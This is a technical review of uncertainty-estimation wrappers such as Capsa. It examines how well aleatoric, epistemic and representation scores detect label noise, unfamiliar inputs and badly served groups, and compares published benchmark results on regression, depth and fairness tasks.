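The base network has three layers of 32 units, and its output consists of straight segments. If it continued past x = 4 at the curve's slope at that point, it would predict 26.7 at x = 6, where the correct value is 36. Without a wrapper, the output would not show the user that it was wrong.

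The code clips the variance layer's test inputs to the training range, so an input of 6 becomes one just below 4. About a third of the test inputs lie outside that range, and the plot doesn't show what the variance layer would output for them.

For the ensemble, the code draws a band of 20 times the epistemic output on each side of the prediction. The notebook describes this output as the variance of the ensemble's predictions, but the code doesn't take its square root. If the output is a variance, the band is as wide as a band of two standard deviations when the standard deviation is 0.1, but ten times as wide when it is 1, so the plot exaggerates the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar regions. If the output is already a standard deviation, the band is ten times too wide everywhere. In both cases, the band can show where the ensemble's predictions disagree more, but not how large the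 error is likely to be.

Students judge the results by eye. The code doesn't measure how well the scores match the planted noise, but such a check would be easy to add, because the predicted standard deviation divided by σ(x) should be about 1 at every input in the training range.

Lolla and colleagues describe a similar "cubic" experiment, but the formula they print is linear, y = x + ε. In their text, ε has a mean of 1.5 and a second parameter of 0.9 at every x, which would shift the whole line upwards and make it equally noisy everywhere. In their caption, the noise is around x = 1.5. Only this version fits their claim that the wrapper detected noise in the centre, and readers can't reproduce the experiment from the printed formula.

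They also report that combining other methods with mean and variance estimation gives a single score that detects both the noise and the missing data. The score may be useful as a general warning, but the user can't tell from it which of the two is the cause.

### Planted and natural label errors

Lolla and colleagues also tested Capsa on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They relabelled 20% of the 7s as 8s, and these relabelled digits made up most of the pictures with the highest aleatoric scores. Another high-scoring picture was already mislabelled in the original data. In a second test, they corrupted a growing share of the labels, and the average score in each class rose as they did so.

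One would expect the average to rise with almost any classifier that learns the label frequencies. With two classes and no added layer, a network has an entropy of 0.47 bits if it has learned that 10% of labels are wrong, and 0.88 bits if it has learned that 30% are. The average also doesn't help identify which pictures have wrong labels.

The first test does concern individual pictures, but its result is harder to interpret than it looks because the aleatoric score depends on the picture and not on its label. Lolla and colleagues randomly chose which 7s to mislabel, so the mislabelled 7s look no different from the others. Unless the network has memorised individual labels, it can learn only that every 7 has the same 20% chance of being labelled 8.

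Suppose there are 6,000 pictures of each digit, so 1,200 of the 7s have the wrong label. If all the 7s get the same high score, a user who inspects the 6,000 highest-scoring pictures finds every wrong label, so the recall (the share of wrong labels found) is 100%. The precision (the share of inspected pictures that are mislabelled) is only 20%. The AUROC would still be about 0.96, because the mislabelled 7s outrank all 54,000 pictures of other digits and tie only with the 4,800 correctly labelled 7s.

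However, if the user ranks only the pictures labelled 8, precision rises to 100%, because every 7 among them is mislabelled. Lolla and colleagues don't state which pictures they ranked, and they don't report precision or recall.

Lolla and colleagues looked for natural ambiguity in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing with separate classes for shirts and for T-shirts and tops. The highest-scoring pictures were hard to assign to either class because their necklines, sleeves and cuts were so similar, while randomly chosen pictures from the two classes were easier to tell apart. The result is sensible, but nobody relabelled the pictures to determine which labels were wrong. They later describe the test as finding noisy labels "with high accuracy" but give no accuracy figure.

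The experiments also don't compare Capsa with a method designed to find label errors, so an engineer can't tell whether a variance layer is a good tool for cleaning a data set.

### Confident learning

Confident learning, a method by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, finds label errors by comparing each label with a classifier's prediction. The classifier must not have been trained on the example it is predicting, so the user splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a network trained on the other parts.

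The method then sets the threshold for each class to the average probability the network gives that class among the examples labelled with it. In the MNIST example, suppose the network gives 7s a probability of 0.80 for "7" and 0.20 for "8", and gives real 8s a probability of 1 for "8". The threshold for "7" is then 0.80. The pictures labelled 8 consist of 6,000 real 8s and 1,200 mislabelled 7s, so the threshold for "8" is (6,000 × 1 + 1,200 × 0.20)/7,200, or about 0.87.

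The method counts an example as probably belonging to a class if the example's probability for that class reaches the class's threshold. If several classes qualify, it chooses the most probable. For example, if two pictures both have probabilities of 0.85 for "7" and 0.15 for "8", the method counts the one labelled 8 as a mislabelled 7 and the one labelled 7 as correct. An aleatoric score computed from the picture alone could be identical for both.

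Each class has its own threshold because the network is more confident on some classes than on others. Some errors still fall short of the threshold, so the method scales up its counts to match the number of examples with each label, which gives an estimate of how many labels in each class are wrong. The user can then remove that many examples, starting with those with the lowest self-confidence, which is the probability of the given label. Self-confidence is 0.15 for the mislabelled picture above and 0.85 for the correctly labelled one.

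*Different Corruptions, Different Signals* (Scott, Luo and Ho, 2026) compares this kind of ranking with several uncertainty scores. The researchers used the loss on the given label, which ranks examples in the same order as low self-confidence, but did not test the thresholds and counts. Ten simulated organisations trained a shared image classifier without pooling their data. Two to eight of them had random wrong labels on 20% to 60% of their examples.

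Scott and colleagues measured how well several uncertainty scores separated wrong labels from correct ones within the same organisation. One came from a variance head that, like Capsa's for classifiers, learned how much noise to add to the class scores. Its training loss also included dropout variance and a penalty on large variances. The other uncertainty scores came from repeated dropout passes.

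The loss detected wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.95 on a set of house-number pictures. Every uncertainty score was at chance, between 0.49 and 0.50. This was almost inevitable because, as with the 7s, the wrong labels were unrelated to the content of the pictures. No score based only on a picture could find a wrong label unless the network had memorised that picture's label.

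The results changed when Scott and colleagues added noise to the pictures instead of the labels. The average entropy of the dropout passes detected the damaged pictures with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.66 on the two data sets, and the loss reached 0.64 on both. An uncertainty score can respond to a damaged picture because the damage is part of its input. A score that takes the label into account makes more sense for checking labels.

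### Whether the two scores respond separately

With an ensemble or repeated dropout, a classifier's total entropy splits into an aleatoric score (the average entropy of the individual predictions) and an epistemic score (the remainder). *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested whether such pairs of scores measure different things. The authors built wrappers for 19 methods and applied nearly all of them to networks pretrained on ImageNet.

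For the twelve methods that allow an entropy split, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet. A correlation of 1 means that both scores put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. With correlations this high, the second score adds little information about why a prediction is uncertain.

Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unavoidable, because ambiguous pictures are also rare in ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this part at no more than 0.45 by comparing disagreement between human labellers, their reference for aleatoric uncertainty, with the networks' own epistemic scores. Errors in those scores could have lowered the correlation, so the unavoidable part may be larger.

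They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary classifier's entropy and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far a picture's features lie from the average features of each class. The Mahalanobis score was the best at detecting distorted pictures, but its setup included pictures with the same kinds and strength of distortion as the test, and its advantage disappeared when the distortion was stronger. It was unrelated to the labellers' disagreement. For almost all the other methods, the correlation with that disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46.

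In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) dispute that a high correlation between the two scores means they fail to separate noise from unfamiliarity. If noisy examples also tend to be unfamiliar, even perfect scores would be correlated. The paper proposes changing one source of uncertainty at a time and checking which score changes.

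In the first experiment, the researchers trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data. The epistemic score should fall as the data set grows, and the aleatoric score should stay the same. In the second, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the training labels, which should raise only the aleatoric score. They then correlated each score with the network's error rate, which they used as a stand-in for the added uncertainty.

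They compared the entropy split with a method that predicts noise on the class scores. The second method separates the average predicted noise from the disagreement between predictions, as an ensemble of Capsa's variance layers does. The table gives the correlations for ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10.

| What changed | Score | Ideal correlation | Predicted noise | Entropy split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
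| Amount of training data | Epistemic | 1 | 0.106 | 0.958 |
| Amount of training data | Aleatoric | 0 | −0.900 | −0.902 |
| Share of shuffled labels | Aleatoric | 1 | 0.974 | 0.927 |
| Share of shuffled labels | Epistemic | 0 | 0.996 | 0.312 |

Both methods detected the added label noise. With predicted noise, though, the epistemic score followed the label noise almost perfectly and barely responded to the amount of data, which is nearly the opposite of what it should do. The entropy split did much better on the epistemic score and had the lower overall error in 15 of 16 comparisons, which covered four data sets and four ways of producing several predictions.

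The negative correlations mean that, with both methods, the aleatoric score rose as the training set grew, even though the noise stayed the same. The length of training may explain this. De Jong and colleagues trained on the smallest sets for a hundred times as many passes to keep the number of weight updates constant. A network that has memorised a few examples tends to make confident predictions, which have low entropy. When the researchers kept the number of passes fixed on a toy data set, the networks underfitted the small sets and gave higher aleatoric scores on them instead. Training for longer could therefore be enough to change the direction of the error.

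The entropy split also limits how high the epistemic score can go. With two classes, the total can't exceed 1 bit, so if the aleatoric score is 0.9 bits, the epistemic score can be at most 0.1. Under heavy label noise, a low epistemic score may reflect this ceiling even if the network has learned very little about the input. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the epistemic score did fall when all the labels were random.

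De Jong and colleagues obtained their best epistemic result with three networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. The epistemic score closely followed the amount of data and correlated at only 0.015 with the error caused by label noise. The aleatoric score still correlated at 0.947 with the error caused by a lack of data. Each figure comes from a single run at four noise levels or four data set sizes, so the figures are less certain than three decimal places suggest.

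Wrappers are often meant for pretrained networks, where the two uncertainties were much less well separated. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a pretrained network on CIFAR-10. The two correlations that should have been zero were about 0.90 and 0.99, though the values are swapped between the paper's text and table. The copies started from the same weights, which may be why their epistemic scores were so small. A wrapper that separates the two uncertainties in a network trained from scratch may therefore fail to do so in a fine-tuned one.

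A correlation shows whether a score changes with the noise, but not by how much. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) proposes dividing the percentage rise in the epistemic score by the percentage rise in the aleatoric score. If random labels raise the aleatoric score by 50% and the epistemic score by 5%, the ratio is 0.1. A user might accept that much leakage even if the correlation were close to 1.

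Training the aleatoric and epistemic scores separately can help keep them distinct. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a language model for reviews with one head for aleatoric uncertainty and an ensemble of heads for epistemic uncertainty. Removing the aleatoric head lowered the aleatoric score's correlation with its reference from 0.785 to 0.356 and left the epistemic correlation unchanged. Adding ensemble heads improved only the epistemic score. However, the aleatoric head needed its own supervision, which an ordinary data set with one label per example may not provide.

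Researchers also disagree about which score planted noise should raise. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) examines models that infer a rule from examples in their input. Corrupting the labels of those examples raised both the aleatoric and epistemic scores. De Jong and colleagues would expect only the aleatoric score to rise, but this paper argues that corrupted examples should mainly raise the epistemic score because they make the rule harder to infer. An experimenter therefore has to decide what the planted change does to the task before running such a test.

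Experiments can also leave the labels unchanged and use estimates from a very large data set as the reference. *Position* (2025) estimates aleatoric uncertainty with five networks trained on about 1.2 million observations, then compares the result with estimates from networks trained on 1% of those observations. The paper concludes that a lack of data can distort the aleatoric estimate. The reference is also an estimate, since it comes from trained networks.

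In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs from 13 real data sets and generated artificial labels from a known distribution over functions. They can therefore calculate, for any training sample, which functions remain plausible and how far a network's prediction is likely to be from the true one.

Suppose the functions that remain plausible give equally likely values of 3, 4 and 5 for some input, and the network predicts 6. The plausible values have a mean of 4 and a variance of 0.67. With squared error, the epistemic uncertainty is this variance plus the squared distance from the prediction to the mean, or 0.67 + (6 − 4)² = 4.67. An ensemble whose members all predict about 6 would give an estimate near zero.

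Most of the 17 methods that Wizgall and colleagues tested followed the variance of the plausible values more closely than the full risk, so they missed the error from biased predictions. Two methods based on Gaussian processes came closest to the correct values, but one of them is not post hoc because it relies on distance-preserving layers. The tests covered only regression on tabular data, so these two methods may not be the best choice for photographs.

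### Errors that people make

Most of these experiments changed labels at random. People are more likely to mislabel some pictures than others, such as the blurry dogs in the Capsa manual. Because the blur is visible, a model could learn to give blurry pictures a higher aleatoric score. Aleatoric scores may therefore be better at finding real labeling errors than the random ones in these experiments, and the Fashion-MNIST result is consistent with this.

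Some real errors are harder to detect than random ones. Suppose a data set contains 100 huskies, 90 of them labelled as wolves. A network trained on these labels might give a husky a 90% probability of being a wolf. The loss is then 0.11 for each wrong label and 2.30 for each correct one, so a user who removed the examples with the highest loss would delete the ten correct labels. Confident learning would have the same problem, because it assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class and that most labels in each class are right.

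Noise and gaps also tend to occur together in real data. Labellers may make more mistakes on a rare breed than on a common one, and the network has fewer examples of it to learn from. An experiment that changes only the noise or only the amount of data doesn't show how the scores behave when both change for the same pictures. De Jong and colleagues also measure averages over a whole data set, and they acknowledge that good separation on average may not hold for individual examples.

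To test how well a score detects real errors, an engineer could ask experts to recheck a random sample of labels, including some with low scores. If the experts check only the highest-scoring pictures, they can measure precision but not recall, because they would miss errors with low scores, such as a husky that the network confidently calls a wolf.

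## Whether the bias score finds the groups a model serves badly

Lolla and colleagues say that networks tend to perform worse on rare combinations of features. If so, engineers could use Capsa's representation score, which is low for rare combinations, to find groups of people a model serves badly.

### Counting combinations of features

The wrapper first compresses each training picture into a few numbers, either with a variational autoencoder or by taking the base network's own features. It then estimates how densely the training examples are packed around each set of values. One option is a kernel estimate, which centres a bell curve on every training example and averages the curves. If a feature has the training values 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0 and each curve has a standard deviation of 0.5, the density is 0.52 at 1.1 and 0.27 at 3.0, so an input at 3.0 counts as rarer than one at 1.1.

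The other option is a histogram, which divides each feature into ranges and counts the examples. Suppose 1,000 faces have two features, lighting and head angle, with two ranges each.

| Combination | Faces | Joint frequency | Product of separate frequencies | Share after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, facing the camera | 750 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 21.1% |
| Bright, turned away | 50 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 5.6% |
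| Dim, facing the camera | 50 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 5.6% |
| Dim, turned away | 150 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 67.6% |

The rarest combinations are the two with 50 faces each. But counting combinations directly doesn't work with many features. With 32 features and five ranges each, there are about 2 × 10²² combinations, and almost all of them would be empty. *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure* (Amini, Soleimany and colleagues, 2019) therefore counts each feature separately and multiplies the frequencies. In the example, 20% of the faces are dim and 20% are turned away, so faces with both features get a product of 0.04 and look rarest, although they are 15% of the data. The product is correct only if the features are independent. The autoencoder's loss pushes them towards independence but doesn't guarantee it.

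### The face experiments

Amini and colleagues used these frequencies to show a face detector more of the rare faces. They trained the detector and an autoencoder together and updated the histograms before each pass through the data. The probability of drawing a face x for training was proportional to

∏ 1/(Qᵢ(x) + α),

where Qᵢ(x) is the frequency of the face's range for feature i. A large α makes all faces almost equally likely, and a small α favours rare ones. Amini and colleagues state that the sample approaches a uniform distribution over the features as α approaches 0. The last column of the table shows what happens at α = 0 when the features aren't independent. Dim, turned faces grow from 15% to 67.6% of the sample, while the two rarest combinations hardly gain.

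The researchers took 200,000 faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and 200,000 pictures without faces from ImageNet. They tested the detector on photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from African and European countries, with labels for sex and for lighter or darker skin. Neither the training nor the resampling used such labels.

Without resampling, mean accuracy over the four combinations of sex and skin tone was 95.13%, with a variance of 28.84 between groups. With the strongest resampling (α = 0.001), the mean rose to 97.36% and the variance fell to 9.43, which is a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points, down from 5.4. The paper shows each group's accuracy only in a chart. Light-skinned men had the highest accuracy, which stayed nearly constant. Accuracy for dark-skinned men rose significantly but never reached that level. If the three groups other than the worst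 had equal accuracy, the published means and variances would put the worst group at 85.8% before resampling and 92.0% after it, and the other three at 98.2% and 99.1%.

MIT News therefore overstates the result when it says the algorithm eliminated bias. It also says the algorithm generated new data samples, but the paper describes sampling existing pictures more often.

The test also doesn't measure false alarms, because every test picture shows a person and the detector succeeds if it finds a face in any part of the picture. A detector that reported a face everywhere would score 100% for all four groups.

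Capsa's later study also used CelebA faces and ImageNet pictures. Lolla and colleagues sorted the faces by their representation score and found that the detector's accuracy rose with the score. They did not report accuracy by sex or skin tone. The result also doesn't show that rarity caused the errors, since the low-scoring faces were often dark or turned away from the camera, which could make them harder to detect even if they were common.

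The evidence linking the score to skin tone comes from looking at pictures of faces. Lolla and colleagues saw darker skin among the low-scoring faces and lighter skin and hair among the high-scoring ones. Amini and colleagues inspected the ten faces with the highest resampling probability and the ten with the lowest. They also changed, one at a time, the numbers the autoencoder uses to represent a face, and saw changes in skin tone, hair or head angle in the decoded faces. These observations suggest that the features contain information about skin tone, but they don't show what share of dark-skinned people receive a low score.

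Lolla and colleagues report that the feature combinations present in dark-skinned men make up 1.49% of the data set, and those in dark-skinned women 8.18%. They don't explain how they assigned sex and skin tone or decided which combinations belonged to each group. It is also hard to judge from a percentage alone whether there are enough examples to learn from. In a set of 200,000 faces, 1.49% is about 3,000 pictures, which may be plenty for a simple task but too few for a difficult one.

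### Rare groups and badly served groups

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how much a group's rarity affects the way a model treats it. They removed some or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data but kept it in the test data. In separate runs, they kept the group and changed some of its positive labels to negative. The table gives the gap between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups in the share of actual positives that the model finds. A gap of 0.08 means eight percentage points.

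| Task and disadvantaged group | Group's share of the data | Original gap | Group removed | 20% of positives relabelled | All positives relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 32% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| High income, unmarried people | 52% | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Employment, non-white people | 11% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 46% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
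| Skin conditions, dark skin | 14% | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The employment data show that a model can treat a rare group about as well as before even when the group is missing from training. The X-ray data show that a model can also treat a common group badly. Women make up nearly half of that set, but mislabelling a fifth of their positive cases opened a larger gap than removing all the women did. A histogram of the pictures doesn't use the labels, so the relabelling wouldn't change it. If the engineer trains the autoencoder together with the task, wrong labels could change the features, but the score still wouldn't show which labels were wrong.

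Wrong labels harm a group most when the other inputs reveal who belongs to it. A classifier could identify a patient's sex from the X-rays with an AUROC of 0.998, so the diagnostic model could learn a separate, wrong rule for women. In the employment data, the AUROC for ethnicity was only 0.68, and relabelling lowered the share of true positives found in both groups, so the gap between them stayed small.

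Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers overemphasise underrepresentation. Their experiments support this for the five tabular data sets they tested, but results from simple models on such data may be a poor guide to face detection. A rule learned from white workers may also predict employment for other workers, whereas a detector trained on light faces may rely on contrasts that are weaker in dark faces. Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that omitting a group can be better than including it with slightly biased labels, but for most of the data sets the difference was smaller than its spread over repeated runs.

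A model can also do badly on a group that is common in its training data if the task is harder for that group. For example, half of the pictures used to train a car's vision model might be taken at night, when distances are harder to estimate. These pictures would get a high representation score even if the model's errors on them were large.

### Density and coordinates

Even the claim that an input is rare can depend on how the network stores its features. Suppose a feature x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another network stores the same information as y = x². The density of y is the density of x divided by the rate at which y changes with x:

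p(y) = 1/(2x).

An input with x = 0.1 now has a density of 5, and one with x = 0.9 has a density of 0.56. The second looks nine times rarer, although both had a density of 1 before. A histogram with equal-width ranges has the same problem. With 1,000 examples and five ranges, each range of x holds 200, while the ranges of y hold 447, 185, 142, 120 and 106.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that for almost any distribution, a reversible change of coordinates can reverse the ranking of points by density. Under mild conditions, such a change can give every point any chosen positive density. Variational autoencoders still have this problem, even though they push their features towards a standard bell curve, because with two or more features a reversible change can swap the densities of two points without changing the overall distribution.

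Defenders of density scores can reply that the features aren't arbitrary, because the network learns them for the task. There is some evidence for this. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) found that the density of features in deep layers was about as well calibrated as measures of epistemic uncertainty that take more computation. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) also uses feature density to estimate epistemic uncertainty, but only with an extractor that roughly preserves distances between inputs.

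Training for a task does not determine feature density, however. Suppose a network has two features, u and v, both between 0 and 1, and its last layer uses only u. Replacing v with v² changes the densities but none of the predictions, so both versions have the same training loss. Le Lan and Dinh argue that the problem remains even if the features contain only information relevant to the task. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that feature collapse can also make an unfamiliar picture look familiar. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) cites experiments in which feature density alone was not enough to indicate whether a prediction was correct.

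An engineer can avoid the problem by choosing categories in advance, such as pictures taken at night, and counting the training examples in each. The share of night pictures doesn't depend on how the network stores brightness. The engineer can also divide the density of the training data by the density of the data seen in use. If the data in use has density 2x, then at x = 0.9 the training density is 1 and the density in use is 1.8, so the ratio is 0.56. In terms of y, the densities are 0.56 and 1, which give the same ratio. The ratio also shows whether an input is rarer in training than in use, which is more informative than its rarity in the training data alone.

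### Searching for errors directly

Other methods start from the model's errors. Slice discovery runs the model on held-out examples with known answers, groups examples with similar features and lists the groups with high error rates. If the model is wrong on 5% of all pictures but on 30% of dimly lit faces (18 of 60), those faces are a badly served group, whether or not they are rare. Someone then has to look at the pictures to work out what they have in common.

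Small groups can have high error rates by chance. With 100 groups of 20 pictures and a true error rate of 5% everywhere, on average one or two groups would have at least four errors, a rate of 20% or more. The engineer should therefore test any suspicious group on new examples.

Multiaccuracy is a condition on the average error in many groups at once. If f(x) is the predicted probability and y is the true answer, 0 or 1, it requires

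|E[c(x)(f(x) − y)]| ≤ ε

for every function c in a chosen collection. A function that is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else tests that group. To audit a model, an engineer trains a second, simpler model to predict the errors f(x) − y from the inputs. If it succeeds on new examples, it has found a pattern in the errors that can be used to correct the predictions.

The group's size affects this test too. If the model overestimates the probability by 0.2 for a group that makes up 10% of the data, the average in the formula is 0.02. For a group that makes up 1%, it is 0.002, so a test with a tolerance of 0.01 would flag the first group but not the second.

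| Method | What it finds | Correct answers needed | Group labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation score | Rare combinations of features | No | No |
| Slice discovery | Similar examples with many errors | Yes | No |
| Multiaccuracy audit | Predictable patterns in the errors | Yes | No |
| Accuracy by named group | Errors in groups chosen in advance | Yes | Yes |

The representation score is therefore most useful before anyone has labelled a test set, for example to decide which pictures to inspect. Once labels exist, searching for the model's errors is a direct way to find the groups it serves badly. None of the error-based methods works if the test labels have the same fault as the training labels, as could happen if doctors had systematically missed a disease in women.

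### Refusing uncertain cases

Selective prediction, which withholds a model's least confident predictions, can widen the gaps between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested it on five data sets in which models can rely on a misleading cue. In CelebA, for example, a model that predicts hair colour can rely on gender. The researchers defined each group by a combination of the correct answer and the cue.

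Refusing more cases raised average accuracy on all five data sets, but on CelebA it lowered the worst group's accuracy. On three others, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, every group improved, but refusing half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy only from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. This widened the gap between them from 12 to 20 percentage points. Measuring confidence with repeated dropout passes gave similar results.

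To explain this, Jones and colleagues use the margin, which is the model's confidence in its prediction, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. A system with threshold t refuses all cases with margins between −t and t. Suppose the margins of two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1 and −0.5. Without refusals, the accuracies are 84% and 31%. With a threshold of 1, they are 96% and 18%. The second group's accuracy falls because most of its confident predictions are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions that includes bell curves, accuracy rises with the threshold if it is at least 50% without refusals, and falls otherwise.

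Training the network to minimise the loss of its worst group, instead of the average loss, partly solved the problem. It made the groups' accuracies more similar, and letting the network refuse some inputs then improved its accuracy on the worst group as well. The method requires group labels during training, which a user of Capsa may not have.

Later results differ between applications. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) found that refusing uncertain cases improved income predictions but left large differences in the rate of missed positives, up to 0.4 between white men and black women. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predicted pupils' answers and refused about 20% of cases. Refusal rates were similar for female pupils, male pupils and those of unspecified gender (19–22%), but were higher in school years 9 to 11 (22–29%) than in years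 5 to 8 (15–18%). But similar refusal rates don't guarantee similar accuracy on the cases the models answer.

The choice of groups can also hide differences. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises studies of refusal for usually checking only broad groups. Suppose a system refuses 10% of young women, 10% of older men, 30% of older women and 30% of young men. If the four groups are equally large, the refusal rate is 20% for each sex and each age group.

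A system that refused inputs with low representation scores would refuse rare inputs by design. If all dark-skinned men had scores among the lowest 5%, and the system refused that 5%, it would never give them an answer. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue that a neutral uncertainty threshold can lead to unlawful discrimination in UK lending if it sends some groups to slower and less consistent manual review more often. They prefer to show the prediction with a warning, which they consider easier to justify under the Equality Act 2010, but they are uncertain whether the warning would improve decisions.

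## Comparisons on standard test sets

Researchers can compare wrappers directly by running them on the same standard test sets. A wrapper's developers usually make the first such comparison, so they choose the competitors, the settings and the measures.

### Capsa on eight regression sets

Lolla and colleagues tested three wrappers on eight regression data sets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI), including Boston house prices and concrete strength. They then tested the autoencoder combined with dropout. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL), for which lower is better. The last column, calculated from the published errors, is the NLL the combination would have if every prediction had the same standard deviation.

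| Data set | Dropout | Autoencoder | Autoencoder and dropout | Ensemble | Combination with a fixed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.28 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.25 | 2.24 |
| Power plant | 2.89 | 2.96 | 2.89 | 2.84 | 2.88 |
| Yacht | 2.40 | 2.64 | 2.08 | 1.04 | 1.91 |
| Concrete | 3.43 | 3.36 | 3.40 | 3.14 | 3.29 |
| Naval | 1.45 | −2.48 | −2.31 | −3.54 | Not computable |
| Energy | 2.12 | 2.00 | 2.03 | 1.40 | 1.92 |
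| Kin8nm | −0.97 | −0.91 | −1.00 | −1.26 | −1.02 |
| Protein | 4.45 | 3.35 | 3.16 | 2.72 | 2.92 |

Adding dropout lowered the autoencoder's NLL on five of the eight sets and raised it on the other three. Lolla and colleagues call the reduction drastic for most sets and conclude that combining wrappers improves the quality of uncertainty estimates, but the plain ensemble had a lower NLL than the combination on all eight. On Boston, the gap between the two is smaller than the spread between runs. On the yacht data it is 1.05, so the ensemble typically gave the true value nearly three times as much probability density as the combination did.

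The combination trained in 53% to 68% of the time the ensemble needed. It also had a lower NLL than dropout alone on seven sets, though by only 0.001 on the power plant data.

The last column shows whether the combination's risk scores improve its NLL. If every prediction has the same standard deviation, equal to the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error), the NLL is ln(typical error) + 1.42. For the yacht data the typical error is 1.63, so the NLL is 0.49 + 1.42 = 1.91, which is better than the combination's 2.08 with its own scores. The fixed standard deviation gives a better NLL on all seven sets where the calculation is possible. It isn't possible for the naval data because the published error rounds to zero.

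This comparison slightly favours the fixed value, because it uses the test-set errors, and on the power plant data the difference is less than 0.01. Still, a risk score that distinguished easy inputs from hard ones should have done clearly better. In the same calculation for the ensemble, the ensemble's own scores do better than the fixed value on all seven sets. One possible reason is that variance between dropout passes measures disagreement and leaves out label noise. Lolla and colleagues don't say whether the networks in their ensemble also predicted a variance, which would have let the ensemble account for that noise.

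### Indoor and outdoor depth

For the depth experiment, Lolla and colleagues used a U-Net, a network that shrinks a picture to extract its main content and then enlarges it to produce a value for every pixel. They trained it on the 27,000 indoor photographs and tested it on indoor scenes it had not seen. For unfamiliar inputs, they used street pictures from ApolloScapes, a driving data set. They computed one uncertainty score for each picture.

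| Wrapper | Test loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0027 ± 0.0002 | None |
| Autoencoder | 0.0027 ± 0.0001 | 0.8855 ± 0.0361 |
| Dropout | 0.0027 ± 0.0001 | 0.9986 ± 0.0026 |
| Ensemble | 0.0023 ± 0.0001 | 0.9989 ± 0.0018 |
| Mean and variance estimation (MVE) | 0.0036 ± 0.0010 | 0.9798 ± 0.0118 |
| Dropout and MVE | 0.0027 ± 0.0001 | 0.9986 ± 0.0026 |
| Autoencoder and dropout | 0.0027 ± 0.0001 | 0.9988 ± 0.0024 |
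| Autoencoder and MVE | 0.0034 ± 0.0012 | 0.9823 ± 0.0102 |

The ensemble had a slightly higher AUROC and a lower test loss than the autoencoder with dropout, although according to the caption the autoencoder outperforms all other epistemic methods. The autoencoder's AUROC of 0.9988 means that its score orders about 12 in 10,000 pairs of pictures wrongly, compared with 11 for the ensemble. Both differences from a perfect score are smaller than the spread, so the test can't rank the best methods. At least two single wrappers had a lower NLL (0.0613 and 0.0532) than the combination (0.0932).

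The test also doesn't distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. MVE is supposed to measure label noise, yet it separated streets from rooms with an AUROC of 0.98. Despite Kendall and Gal's warning about noise estimates on unfamiliar inputs, the network happened to predict more noise for streets, perhaps because they contain features, such as long distances, that go with large errors indoors. Streets and rooms differ in so many ways that almost any score affected by the picture's content might separate them.

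The autoencoder did worst, although its score is the only one that directly measures how unusual a picture looks. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis (2023) argue that earlier uncertainty methods for depth mainly targeted noise in the image, and propose using reconstruction error to detect unfamiliar pictures. Capsa's result suggests that reconstruction error doesn't work equally well with every autoencoder. Streets may include large smooth areas of road and sky, which are easy to reconstruct.

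In one picture that Lolla and colleagues examined, the measured distances are wrong in a patch near a person's shoulder, and the MVE wrapper gave that patch a high uncertainty. As with the mislabelled digits, the score depends only on the picture, so the wrapper can't have detected the wrong distances directly, but it may have learned that the sensor often fails in such places. Lolla and colleagues also altered indoor pictures slightly to mislead the network. The uncertainty scores of the altered and original pictures differed more as the alterations grew stronger.

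### Selective question answering

Themis AI applied Capsa to two language models, both now old, in *Uncertainty-aware Language Modeling for Selective Question Answering* (Yang, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2023). BERT, with about 108 million weights, had to mark the passage in a text that answers a question. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, had to write its own answers.

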